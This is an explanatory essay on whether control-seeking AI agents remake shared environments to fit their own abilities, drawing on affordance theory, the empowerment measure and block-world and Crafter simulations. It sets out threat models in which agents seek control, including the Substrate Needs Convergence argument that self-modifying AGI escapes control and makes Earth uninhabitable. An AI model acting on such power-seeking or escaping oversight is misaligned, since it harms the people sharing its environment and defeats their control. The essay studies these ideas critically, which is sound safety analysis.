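# AI agents that reshape their environments to suit their own capabilities

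## The claim that control-seeking agents remake shared environments

A staircase lets people who can climb move between floors, but it stops people in wheelchairs and most wheeled robots. Builders rarely mean to keep anyone out. They build for bodies like their own, which creates obstacles for other kinds of bodies. Because stairs block wheelchairs, the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ABA Accessibility Standards*, which covers federal buildings, does not include them in the components of an accessible route. The permitted components are walking surfaces, doorways, ramps, curb ramps, elevators and, in some places, platform lifts. Any change of level greater than half an inch needs something other than a step.

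Artificial agents can also change their surroundings. Robots move objects, coding agents rewrite the software they work in, and people rebuild places so that machines work better in them. Some writers on AI safety argue that agents that gain from having more control tend to remake the world to fit their own abilities, and that the people who share that world lose by it. A few expect the process to end in human extinction. Much of the evidence on these claims comes from other fields, including information theory, robotics, evolutionary biology and ecology.

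### Agents, embodiment and affordances

An agent, broadly, is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses what to do in response. People, beavers, delivery robots and programs that edit code are all agents. The environment is everything outside the agent. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes the two as a loop. At time *t* the agent reads its sensors, *S*ₜ, and picks an action, *A*ₜ. The action changes the state of the rest of the world, *R*ₜ₊₁. That state determines what the sensors register next, *S*ₜ₊₁, and the agent chooses again.

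An agent's embodiment is the set of sensors and actions with which it takes part in this loop. Programs have embodiments too, although the word suggests a physical body. A coding agent senses the files and error messages it can read, and acts through the commands it can run. If it is given permission to edit a second code repository, its embodiment changes even though its hardware stays the same.

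What an agent can do also depends on its surroundings, and the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" to describe this. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill. A level, flat, wide and rigid surface affords support, but how wide and rigid it must be depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Similarly, whether steps afford climbing depends on the length of the climber's legs.

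Psychologists still disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view treats it as a disposition of the object, as fragility is a disposition of glass, and pairs it with an ability of the animal, so "climbable" goes with "able to climb". Others hold that an affordance is a relation between the animal and a feature of its environment. The dispute matters little here, because on both views a change to either the animal or the environment can create or destroy the possibility of acting. An affordance also does not depend on what the agent wants. An apple affords eating to a person even when that person is not hungry, but not to a cat.

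### Telling a better position from a better world

Suppose a wheeled robot would benefit from reaching more of a building. It could wait beside the elevator, which gives it access to most floors, or get a ramp built over the steps. Its makers could also modify it to climb stairs. Tom's Guide's *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs* describes a cleaning robot that climbed a staircase in about three minutes in September 2026. All three options extend what the robot can do, but only the ramp changes the building.

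*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) offered a way to tell whether an agent has changed its environment or only its own position in it. The agents in the paper acted to raise their empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's possible actions can influence what it later observes. An agent in a maze can raise its empowerment by walking to the centre, where more places are within reach. An agent in a world of movable blocks can raise it by building a way up. If a similar agent then replaces the first, it finds the maze unchanged, but in the block world it can use what the first agent built. The first agent changed the world if the gain remains after that agent is removed.

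This replacement test needs a condition that Salge and Polani did not state, which is that the newcomer must start where the first agent started. If it starts where the first agent ended up, it inherits the position at the centre of the maze along with everything else, and the test cannot separate the two cases. With this condition, the test also rules out changes to the agent itself, because an ordinary vacuum that replaces a stair-climbing one still cannot climb the stairs.

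It also matters who the newcomer is, because a newcomer shows only whether the world has improved for its own kind. Testing whether people have gained or lost therefore requires a human newcomer. Salge and Polani considered only similar agents and concluded, hopefully, that an agent that raises its own empowerment by rebuilding would raise that of others too, so a group of such agents could improve their world together, like insects building a hive. The inference is sound for agents that share an embodiment, as insects in a hive largely do, but it leaves open what happens to those who don't.

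### Direct reshaping and accommodation

So far, the agent has changed the environment itself, which is direct reshaping. Quite often, people make the changes instead so that an automated system works better. This is called accommodation.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a current example of direct reshaping, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, alters the codebases it works on and so creates new affordances for its own later operation. The paper likens this to niche construction, the biologists' term for organisms modifying the environments that exert natural selection on them or on others. The example is weak evidence, since a human programmer who tidies a codebase also makes later work easier for colleagues and machines.

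*Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020), a comparison of robot deployments during COVID-19, gives an example of adapting a building to suit robots. A robot that can open doors and travel between floors in a building designed for people is slow and expensive to develop. It can be quicker and cheaper to alter the building, for instance by adding a wireless link to an elevator so that a simple robot can call it without pressing a button.

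Changes that people make to accommodate machines should be distinguished from changes that machines make themselves, because the two are evidence for different things. A robot with no interest in control can still end up with its own elevator link because the building's owner wanted deliveries on the fourth floor. Many such retrofits would show that people rebuild for machines, but not what the machines would do unaided. The remedies also differ. One could train or restrict an agent that reshapes too much, whereas the building's owner responds to prices, regulations and complaints from tenants. Some cases are mixed, such as when an agent asks or pays a contractor to make a change. The agent made the choice even though a person does the work, so counting the change as evidence about people alone would be misleading.

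### The argument in five premises

The argument that people stand to lose can be set out as follows:

1. Agents that seek control, or have tasks that reward it, change their environment.
2. The changes fit the agents' own abilities.
3. People share that environment, and the changes last.
4. What suits the agents suits people worse.
5. The changed environment favours more agents of the same kind, so the loss to people compounds.

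The first three premises imply only that a shared world will drift toward suiting the abilities of the agents in it. Premise 4 adds that this drift is a loss for people, and premise 5 adds that the loss grows. If premise 4 were false and the feedback in premise 5 still operated, the same process could keep making the world better for people. Accommodation could take the place of premise 1. If agents rebuilt nothing, people might rebuild the world for them, and the other four premises would apply much as before.

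People are the obvious precedent for premise 1. Gibson argued that humans have altered the shapes and substances of their surroundings to change what those surroundings offer them. Artificial agents might not do the same, because rebuilding takes time and materials, and an agent with a short task may never gain enough to justify it. Moving somewhere better might be enough, or the maker might improve the machine, as with the vacuum. The premise would be doubtful if agents that could gain from rebuilding, and had the means, mostly left their surroundings unchanged.

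Salge and colleagues illustrate Premise 2 intuitively with an explorer who comes across the ruins of Machu Picchu. The explorer can see at once that humans built them, because the stairs suit human legs, the doors fit a human shape and the shelters provide what humans need. If the premise is right, agents with different embodiments should leave behind recognisably different worlds. It would fail if they all built much the same thing, or if they simply copied human designs. Copying is a real possibility for systems that learned to write code from code that people wrote for each other. A robot with human proportions would also have little reason to change stairs built for people.

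On premise 3, Gibson wrote, "There is only one world, however diverse, and all animals live in it." Agents and people inevitably share the world as a whole, but they don't have to share every part of it. A warehouse that no person enters is hardly a shared environment, and a coding agent may work in a temporary copy of a system that disappears when the task ends. The premise would be weaker if agents mostly worked in places like these, or if people could easily undo the agents' changes and did so. Isolation has limits, though, because a warehouse without people still draws on the same land and electricity as its neighbours.

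Premise 4 starts from a difference in abilities. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, expects such agents to have affordances very unlike those of humans. This difference need not lead to conflict. Gibson thought that humans, in making life easier for themselves, had made it harder for most other animals, and the premise predicts the same pattern with machines in the human role. But replacing the staircase with a ramp would let both robots and wheelchair users through, and people on foot could still walk up. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* notes that the ramps, wide spaces and automatic doors that accessibility laws increasingly require also help robots get around.

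Objections to delivery robots' presence on sidewalks are easily confused with objections to changing the sidewalks to suit them. Critics say the robots block pedestrians, especially wheelchair users, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). The official who runs the robot program in Santa Monica, where one company operates 50 to 100 of them, says complaints are infrequent, though the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often people have to go around a robot. These critics object to the robots' presence, but many residents already want the changes that would suit the robots, such as better curb ramps and repairs to broken sidewalks. One operator also reports the hazards its robots encounter to BlindSquare, a navigation app for people who are blind or have low vision.

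Designers can sometimes look for such overlaps on purpose. Zhi, Yu and Lien (2020), in *Designing Human-Robot Coexistence Space*, built a program that arranges the objects in a room to suit the preferences of the person using it and to leave an autonomous wheelchair enough space to manoeuvre. The program can do this because it takes both sets of requirements into account. An agent that pursues only its own control ignores people's requirements, so whether people gain or lose from what it builds is a matter of luck. The case for premise 4 therefore needs, besides differing bodies, either real conflicts between the two sets of requirements or agents that ignore people's requirements when meeting them would involve some sacrifice.

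The last premise claims both that each change favours more machines and that the loss to people compounds. The first can be true without the second. Once an elevator has been modified for robots, a second robot is cheaper to introduce, so the change does favour more of them. But the second robot needs no further change to the elevator, so any loss to people from the retrofit happens only once. For the loss to compound, each round of change has to prompt another or leave people less able to resist the next. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how this could happen: the abilities people bring to an AI system's next deployment are partly a product of its earlier deployments, as when students form their habits of thought with an AI tutor. Evidence against the premise would be changes that level off, that help people manage without further automation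 as much as they help machines, or that the next generation of machines no longer needs, as with ramps once robots can climb stairs.

### Harm without hostility

The five premises don't require an agent to wish anyone harm, only to ignore people's affordances when it chooses what to change. In a 2015 answer that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said the risk was competence rather than malice, since someone in charge of a hydroelectric project can flood an anthill without hating ants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that even an assistant working faithfully for its user can erode a bystander's agency.

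The strongest published version of the claim does not depend on what the agents intend. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a theory explained in a series of posts of the same name, holds that evolutionary pressure would push any self-sufficient AGI to expand itself until, in the long run, the Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a 2024 essay that summarises the theory without endorsing it, sets out the argument in nine steps. On this argument, no system can foresee all the effects of machinery that repairs and modifies itself, so some of its parts will come to favour growth more than the system intended. Selection will preserve those parts, and no achievable amount of control can hold them back. Because silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs, and machines have the advantage in competition, biological life disappears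 as a side effect.

The incompatibility of needs is the most extreme form of premise 4, and the essay introduces it with the words "Seems non-controversial." It supports the premise with the heat and toxic chemicals used to make silicon wafers, the damage industry has done to the environment, and a remark that hybrids of machine and organism would only move the conflict inside the hybrid. The readers who replied mostly discussed other points, and two of them called the limits of control the main crux. The wafer example shows little, because the deadly conditions exist inside furnaces and tanks, and people work in the same building. An uninhabitable planet would follow only if there were a reason for those conditions to spread. The essay's better argument supplies that reason through incentives. It says that humans depend on the living world and so have a reason to stop short of destroying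 it, whereas machines would have no such reason built in.

Remmelt, in *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, defends the incompatibility at greater length. Human bodies run on continuous organic reactions, so they need something near room temperature throughout their lives. Hardware is made of chemically inert material that stays stable over a far wider range and takes extreme heat to shape. However, that wider range includes room temperature, which is a reason to expect overlap. Remmelt replies that temperature is a misleading example because it can be measured and controlled, and that machines would also have innumerable subtler needs that no built-in correction could reach, most of which would not coincide with ours. The conclusion then depends on conditions that the post does not specify.

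One commenter proposed that a well-intentioned AI could move to biological hardware, or keep most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets. Remmelt replied that a machine made of living tissue would no longer be artificial in the relevant sense, and that the second proposal assumes the AI stays well-intentioned, which is the point in dispute. The reply has some force against the commenter, but it makes the argument depend again on the limits of control. The theory also concerns machines that run their own mines and chip factories. Delivery robots and coding agents depend on people for mining and chipmaking, so a conflict over temperature or chemistry would not explain why the places they share with people would get worse.

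## Empowerment as a measure of control

Testing the five premises requires a measure of how much control an agent has and how much a new wall or ramp changes that control. Counting the agent's possible actions is unreliable, because several actions often have the same result. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines the measure that guided the agents in the maze and the block world, and it treats influence as communication. The agent sends a message by acting, the message travels through the world, and the agent reads it with its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could send to its sensors this way.

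### From uncertainty to channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory and starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain the value of a variable *X* is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each value x, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely places has an entropy of 3 bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

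Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who already knows *X*. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information, or how much *X* reveals about *Y*:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a robot has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off, and presses each half the time. Its choice of button determines whether the lamp is on, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If faulty wiring makes the lamp do the opposite 11% of the time, the mutual information drops to about half a bit. At 50% it is zero, because the choice of button no longer affects the lamp.

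Mutual information also depends on the robot's habits. If the robot only ever presses one button, the figure is zero even though the lamp works perfectly. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest value that any distribution of inputs could achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. For an agent that takes *n* actions starting at time *t*, it is

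𝔈ₙ = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions of the *n* actions

Empowerment is normally calculated from a particular state of the world, so each state has its own value. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the world influences the agent's actions. Without that assumption, someone who switches on a lamp every evening at dusk would appear to control the sunset.

### Counting reachable outcomes

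The formula simplifies in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result. The actions determine the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure.

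A robot that senses only its own location and can reach eight cells of a room in the time allowed has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a new wall leaves it only two reachable cells, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. A door in the wall restores the other 2 bits if the robot can open it and get through in time. A door with a round knob would restore them for a person in the same spot but not for a robot without a gripper, while an automatic door would restore them for both.

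Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra bit means twice as many outcomes, and an additional option adds more when an agent has few. Going from two reachable cells to three adds 0.58 bits, whereas going from eight to nine adds only 0.17.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated the empowerment of an agent near a box on an infinite grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, so after *n* steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. With five steps and no box, it can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 220 outcomes, because two routes to the same cell can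 leave the box in different places.

If the agent can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. An agent that sees the box can tell more outcomes apart, but it has no more power over the world. A robot with fine sensors could therefore score higher than a person in the same room without being able to do more there, which makes comparisons between different kinds of agent unreliable. It is safer to compare each agent with itself before and after a change to the room, with its sensors held fixed.

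### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment in this original sense ignores how the agent behaves. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests imagining the agent without its controller, as an "empty shell". *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of empowerment potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, the influence that a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) actually achieves. In its example, a mountain summit has high potential empowerment because a hiker there could take any of many trails. A hiker who picks different trails and walks down them exercises effective empowerment and uses up some of the potential along the way.

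Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of policies could achieve from a given starting point. In the eight-cell room, a robot that always drives straight to its charger has a potential empowerment of 3 bits but an effective empowerment of zero, because its actions never vary and so carry no information. A low effective score can therefore mean either that an agent is helpless or that it reliably does one thing.

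Effective empowerment is nonetheless the version that researchers can estimate by watching an agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) did this for agents built on language models, which read a description of their situation and reply with an action. In one test, the agent started in the corner of a five-by-five grid and had to reach randomly chosen cells. When immovable boxes enclosed the agent, it could only move back and forth between two squares, and its effective empowerment was very low. Effective empowerment was higher when there was an open route among the boxes, and higher still when the boxes enclosed the agent but could be pushed, because moving them gave it more options. The ability to alter an environment can therefore increase effective empowerment, measured in bits, more than an open path does. The agents were following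 instructions to reach a goal, however, and were not seeking control.

### The choice of horizon and variables

The person doing the calculation must choose the number of steps, *n*. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room whose walls lie just beyond its next step scores the same as an agent in an open field. A very long horizon can also hide differences. In a ten-by-ten maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so every position scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out to them.

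The horizon matters particularly for construction. If breaching a wall takes twenty steps, an agent that relied on a five-step calculation would see no benefit in breaching it, because the calculation leaves out the space behind the wall. In grid worlds that Ji and colleagues studied, empowerment could be highest in the middle of each half of a room when the horizon was short, whereas with a longer horizon it was highest in the doorway between them.

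The standard formula also depends only on the final observation, so it can miss control over the path the agent takes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an example of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control over the path. Some later versions of empowerment fix this by measuring influence over the whole sequence of states.

Designers also have to decide which variables to include when measuring empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used empowerment to train a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when they included all 42 variables, including its joint angles and position, but went to the ball when they included only the ball's position. In a survival game, they left out health and hunger because an agent seeking control over those would have to be able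 to make itself ill as well as healthy. These decisions were sensible, but through them the designers had already partly determined what the agent would seek control over.

### Empowerment and pliable surroundings

Empowerment has a counterpart that measures influence in the opposite direction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its later actions. The paper treats agent and environment alike, since each responds to the history of their interaction, the agent with an action and the environment with an observation. An environment can therefore have plasticity too, which is how much its responses depend on what the agent did. This is the same flow of information as the agent's empowerment, so the two quantities are equal. Likewise, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment.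 These results apply to effective empowerment, because they concern a particular agent in a particular environment.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. Each is the other's environment, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bets, and Bob has more to respond to.

They also prove that an agent cannot maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity over the same stretch of time. The total information that its actions and observations share is the sum of the flows in the two directions. The length of the interaction and the number of possible actions and observations limit this total, so once the total reaches its limit, increasing one flow reduces the other. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random,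 so the mouse has no control but receives new information at every step. At the other end, the lever determines the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing about how the light would otherwise have behaved.

The equality holds by definition, even for an agent with no preferences, so it does not show that agents prefer pliable surroundings. That preference follows only if the agent seeks empowerment or has a task that control would help with. Such an agent has reason to want surroundings that respond to its own actions in ways its sensors register. For example, a program that can only edit files has no influence over wet clay, which a person can shape by hand.

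The result also doesn't show that an agent would make its surroundings easier to control, since the mouse can walk to the room where the lever works. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues listed two ways to raise empowerment, neither of which involved changing the environment: an agent could move to a place where its actions have more reliable effects, or modify its own sensors and actuators.

The trade-off between learning and control gives an agent that still needs to learn how its surroundings behave a reason not to control them completely, because it would lose information by doing so. This restraint is weak, because the trade-off applies within a single period of time, and an agent could learn first and take control afterwards.

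When an agent's environment includes people, some of the responsiveness the agent gains may consist of people responding to it. Those people do not necessarily lose influence, because below the ceiling Alice and Bob can both become more empowered. Whether bystanders lose influence in practice depends on the situation.

### Weaknesses of the measure

One difficulty is that empowerment can require a lot of computation. An agent with five possible actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. In a noisy world, an algorithm must also search for the best probability distribution over all of them. Salge and colleagues made their block-world experiments feasible by sampling the sequences, which works well in deterministic worlds but adds some randomness to the agent's choices. Language adds another problem, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1,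 y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts distinct strings would treat them as two. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise such equivalents. In small games where they could also calculate the true values, the estimates matched the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They could not check the estimates this way in the web-browsing tasks where they then applied the method.

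A deeper problem is that empowerment counts control over things that don't matter. Klyubin and colleagues noted that if evolution maximised empowerment, an animal living in total darkness would keep its eyes and an ability to produce flashes, even if the flashes were useless. Similarly, a robot arm gains almost 10 bits of empowerment if it can place a cup at a thousand positions within a single millimetre and tell them apart. Ji and colleagues proved more generally that, in worlds with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit to an agent pursuing any smoothly varying reward shrinks toward zero.

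Potential empowerment also includes options that the agent would never use or could not work out how to use. An elevator whose buttons all lead to the wrong floors has the same empowerment as one that works, because each button still leads to a different floor. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) observes that the measure in effect assumes a fully rational actor. It proposes instead estimating how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have, if they tried, and combining these likelihoods into a score called individual power. This score falls as people become more prone to mistakes, whereas empowerment does not.

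Empowerment does not measure whether the options are worth having. A room with eight empty cells scores 3 bits, while a room with two cells, one of which contains food, scores only 1 bit. This matters less for agents that don't yet know what they will need. Ji and colleagues showed that in worlds with a finite number of states, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum level of average reward, so long as the rewards are random and favour no state over another. The guarantee fails once some states matter more than others, as the cell with food does to a hungry agent. In practice, Song and colleagues still found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance in text games, web browsing and tool use. That correlation may not hold elsewhere, because people design such environments around tasks, so much of what an agent can change there has some bearing on those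 tasks.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a person's empowerment limits how reliably they can achieve a range of distinct goals. Someone who can bring about only two outcomes, for example, cannot achieve eight different ones. But high empowerment does not guarantee that people can achieve their goals. An assistant that maximised a user's empowerment might choose an interface with thousands of irrelevant settings over one that let the user achieve every goal they might have. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and goal-based measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time. A low empowerment score is therefore better evidence about a person's situation than a high one. If rebuilding a street leaves a pedestrian with very little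 empowerment, it has certainly restricted what they can achieve there, but a gain in empowerment might consist entirely of options they have no use for.

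## Experiments in which agents rebuild their surroundings to gain control

Simulations are the simplest way to test whether agents that seek control change their environment, because a programmer can make empowerment an agent's only motive and give it a world it can alter. Salge and Polani did this in 2013 with a small world of earth blocks, loosely modelled on the computer game Minecraft. Within about 100 steps, their agent had built a rough staircase to the upper part of the world. An agent that chose its actions at random left the ground almost unchanged, so the ability to move blocks was not enough to explain the staircase. In a world full of earth, the empowerment-seeking agent dug tunnels instead.

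### One controller, three bodies

A year later, Salge and colleagues put the same kind of controller into three different bodies. The climber could step up onto a single block, and it fell if nothing was beneath it. The non-climber was the same except that any block in its way stopped it. The flyer could move straight up and down and never fell.

Each agent started on top of five solid layers of earth in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. It acted for 1,000 turns. On each turn it could move, wait, pick up a neighbouring block, put down the block it was carrying or destroy that block. It could carry only one block at a time. Blocks did not fall, even when placed in mid-air.

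Before each turn, the controller simulated every available action and estimated how much empowerment the agent would have afterwards. To make each estimate, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of fifteen actions and counted the different places where the agent ended up. It then chose the action with the highest count. The controller had no instruction to build anything, and it counted only the agent's own location, so a block was valuable only if it helped the agent get somewhere. The controller also had a perfect model of the world, so the agents did not have to learn what digging or climbing would do.

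Agents with the three bodies changed their worlds in very different ways. The climber usually dug down first, then stacked the blocks into staircases to the upper levels. The pit usually worked as a staircase too. The flyer had no use for blocks, so it removed and destroyed them. It reliably cleared the central column but often left the corners standing, because clearing them gained too little to justify leaving the middle. The non-climber mostly stayed where it was, since it could not have climbed back out of a hole. Salge and colleagues thought that an observer could work out how each agent could move from the arrangement of the blocks alone.

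The agents had no human designs to copy, so this is good evidence for premise 2, that the changes fit the agents' own abilities. The evidence for premise 1 is more mixed. The non-climber sought empowerment and could dig as well as the others, yet it changed almost nothing. Its controller even counted places it could reach only by digging toward its empowerment, although going there would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that avoids this by counting only states from which an agent can return.

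### Trying one body in another's world

Throughout each run, Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in the agent's position. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in their own world than the other would have had there. If the flyer had scored higher in both worlds, the reason could simply have been that flying is a better way to get around.

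The climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700, and between turns 500 and 600 its half-finished world also suited the flyer. This was an accident, since the controller took no account of flyers, and the finished world suited the flyer less well than the climber. The non-climber did badly in most worlds. Even the world it had arranged for itself gave it less empowerment than it gave the other two. An agent with few abilities can therefore have the least empowerment even in a world that nobody has rebuilt, so a low score does not by itself show that another agent's building did harm.

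The non-climber's world is a useful baseline because it was nearly untouched. The climber and the flyer both had less empowerment there than in the worlds they made for themselves, so rebuilding helped them both. The comparisons don't show whether the flyer was worse off in the climber's world than on untouched ground, since a world that suits its builder best can still be an improvement for everyone.

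The estimates also depended on position, because the substitute started wherever the builder was. For example, a climber that replaces a flyer in mid-air falls down the shaft. The substitutes could also have rebuilt the world themselves, but the estimates include only what they could have done in fifteen steps.

In 2013, Salge and Polani expressed the hope that such agents would improve their world together. That holds for a climber that inherits a staircase, but a flyer that inherits one benefits only by luck. Even similar agents might struggle to build together. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent whose actions others cannot predict adds noise, which lowers the others' empowerment, and that building together would probably require some communication.

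### Building under threat

Salge and colleagues then added lava to the climber's world. An agent next to lava dies, after which its commands no longer move it. It can then reach only one place, so its empowerment is zero. The controller therefore avoids death without a separate penalty for it.

In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. Nearly every agent immediately picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent finished the bridge within 50 turns. The controller compared only states that were one action away, so it could not plan the whole sequence in advance. It built the bridge because each step increased the number of places the agent could reach, first when it picked up a block near the stream and again when it put the block down over the lava. A project whose first step reduced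 the agent's options would be harder to start, although randomness in the estimates might sometimes lead the agent to take that step anyway.

In another world, the lava started above the ground and spread every five turns. Salge and colleagues watched about 50 runs from the same starting position, and no agent died. Most often, the agent made an island by placing a block at the level of the lava and standing on it. Other agents dug a hole, sealed it above them and excavated a network of tunnels, which gave them more empowerment than an island did. A few stopped the flow with dams and trenches.

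These runs differed only in their random sampling. Early on, every action scored about the same (55 to 65 reachable places), so the agent's actions depended on chance. Its early digging then affected which defence was available later. Although an agent's body limits what is worth building, agents with the same body in the same world left islands in some runs and caves or dams in others.

Sampling can also determine whether an agent acts at all. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018), an agent started on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge already leading to a much larger area. Crossing would have greatly increased its empowerment but required a very specific series of four moves. With far fewer samples than in 2014, the original method headed for the bridge in only 2% of trials, compared with 52% for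 the best of the new search methods. An agent may therefore leave its surroundings alone because it failed to detect what it could gain, and better search could lead the same motive to have larger effects.

### Seeking control in a survival game

The largest of the 2014 worlds had 168 cells. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes a bigger test in a faster version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and deals with monsters that become more numerous at night. The game recognises 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment without rewarding them for any of these achievements.

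Counting every outcome is not feasible in a game of this size, so the method trains two policies. The first learns a set of skills, each with its own code. A neural network classifier predicts which code the agent was using from the situation in which the skill began and what happened later. More accurate predictions indicate that the agent can bring about more distinguishable outcomes from that starting point, which gives a lower bound on its empowerment there. The second policy seeks control by learning to reach situations where this estimate is high. In each game, the second policy plays the first 100 steps, and a randomly chosen skill plays up to 900 more.

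After a billion training steps, the agents consistently unlocked seven or eight achievements per game. The previous best for an agent without external rewards was about 5.5 with the same amount of training, set by an agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) that looked for situations with unpredictable futures. Hafner reported scores equivalent to about 14 achievements for human experts and about nine for an agent that learned from rewards for only a million steps. The set-ups differ, but seeking empowerment still looks like a slow way to learn this game.

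In one game that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the control-seeking policy collected wood, put down a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Skills that took over from there made a pickaxe, planted a sapling and built a furnace. Some agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as a house for defence against enemies. Agents rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting, so survival alone does not explain the toolmaking.

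The crafting table is better evidence for premise 1 than the house, though the house is more striking. The control-seeking policy placed the table, which lets a player standing beside it make tools. House-building is one of the skills the agent carries out after the switch, when the reward for a skill depends on whether the classifier can recognise it, not on whether it increases the agent's control.

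Some of the walls could simply be by-products of skills that use up materials. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, so the classifier's input did not include the house. Placing a table uses up wood and planting uses up a sapling, and both changes appear in the inventory whether or not the result keeps zombies out. Protection may still have contributed, since a dead agent has no further control over its inventory.

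The training schedule adds to the doubt. For the first 30% of training, the reward for skills omitted a correction that turns it into an estimate of empowerment, because the correction discourages exploration. The house appeared early in training, possibly before the correction was introduced. When Ji and colleagues applied the correction from the start, the agents learned far fewer achievements, and when they never applied it, the agents learned more than nine. Much of what the agents could do in the game therefore depended on exploration.

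It is also unclear how common the building was. The main examples of houses, toolmaking and survival come from one training run each. The paper's appendix shows selected pictures of placed tiles from the other four runs, so some building happened in all five, but Ji and colleagues do not count how often it happened or test whether a finished house raised the agent's empowerment. Houses are also not specific evidence of a control-seeking motive, since Hafner found that agents rewarded for achievements built them too, along with tunnels and bridges.

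In the other environments that Ji and colleagues tried, including the simulated ant's arena, agents could gain control just by moving. A robot gripper, for instance, moved behind three cubes and stayed there, well placed to use its skills to knock them in different directions. It could have arranged the cubes first, but its control-seeking policy did not.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an agent seeking empowerment can get stuck on a single controllable object with many states, a problem it calls "camping on a toy". Other agents might interrupt this by disturbing the object, or each might settle on its own toy. Either way, premise 1 would hold only where rebuilding gives more control than the available toys.

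### Other motives and shared worlds

Agents can also take control of things to make their surroundings more predictable. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to minimise surprise, and the agents learned to play Tetris, keep a humanoid robot on its feet and escape enemies in a maze. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave agents the related aim of reducing their uncertainty about the world and making its future states more predictable. These agents learned to find moving objects and take control of them. Agents that maximise empowerment are therefore not the only ones that tend to interfere with their surroundings.

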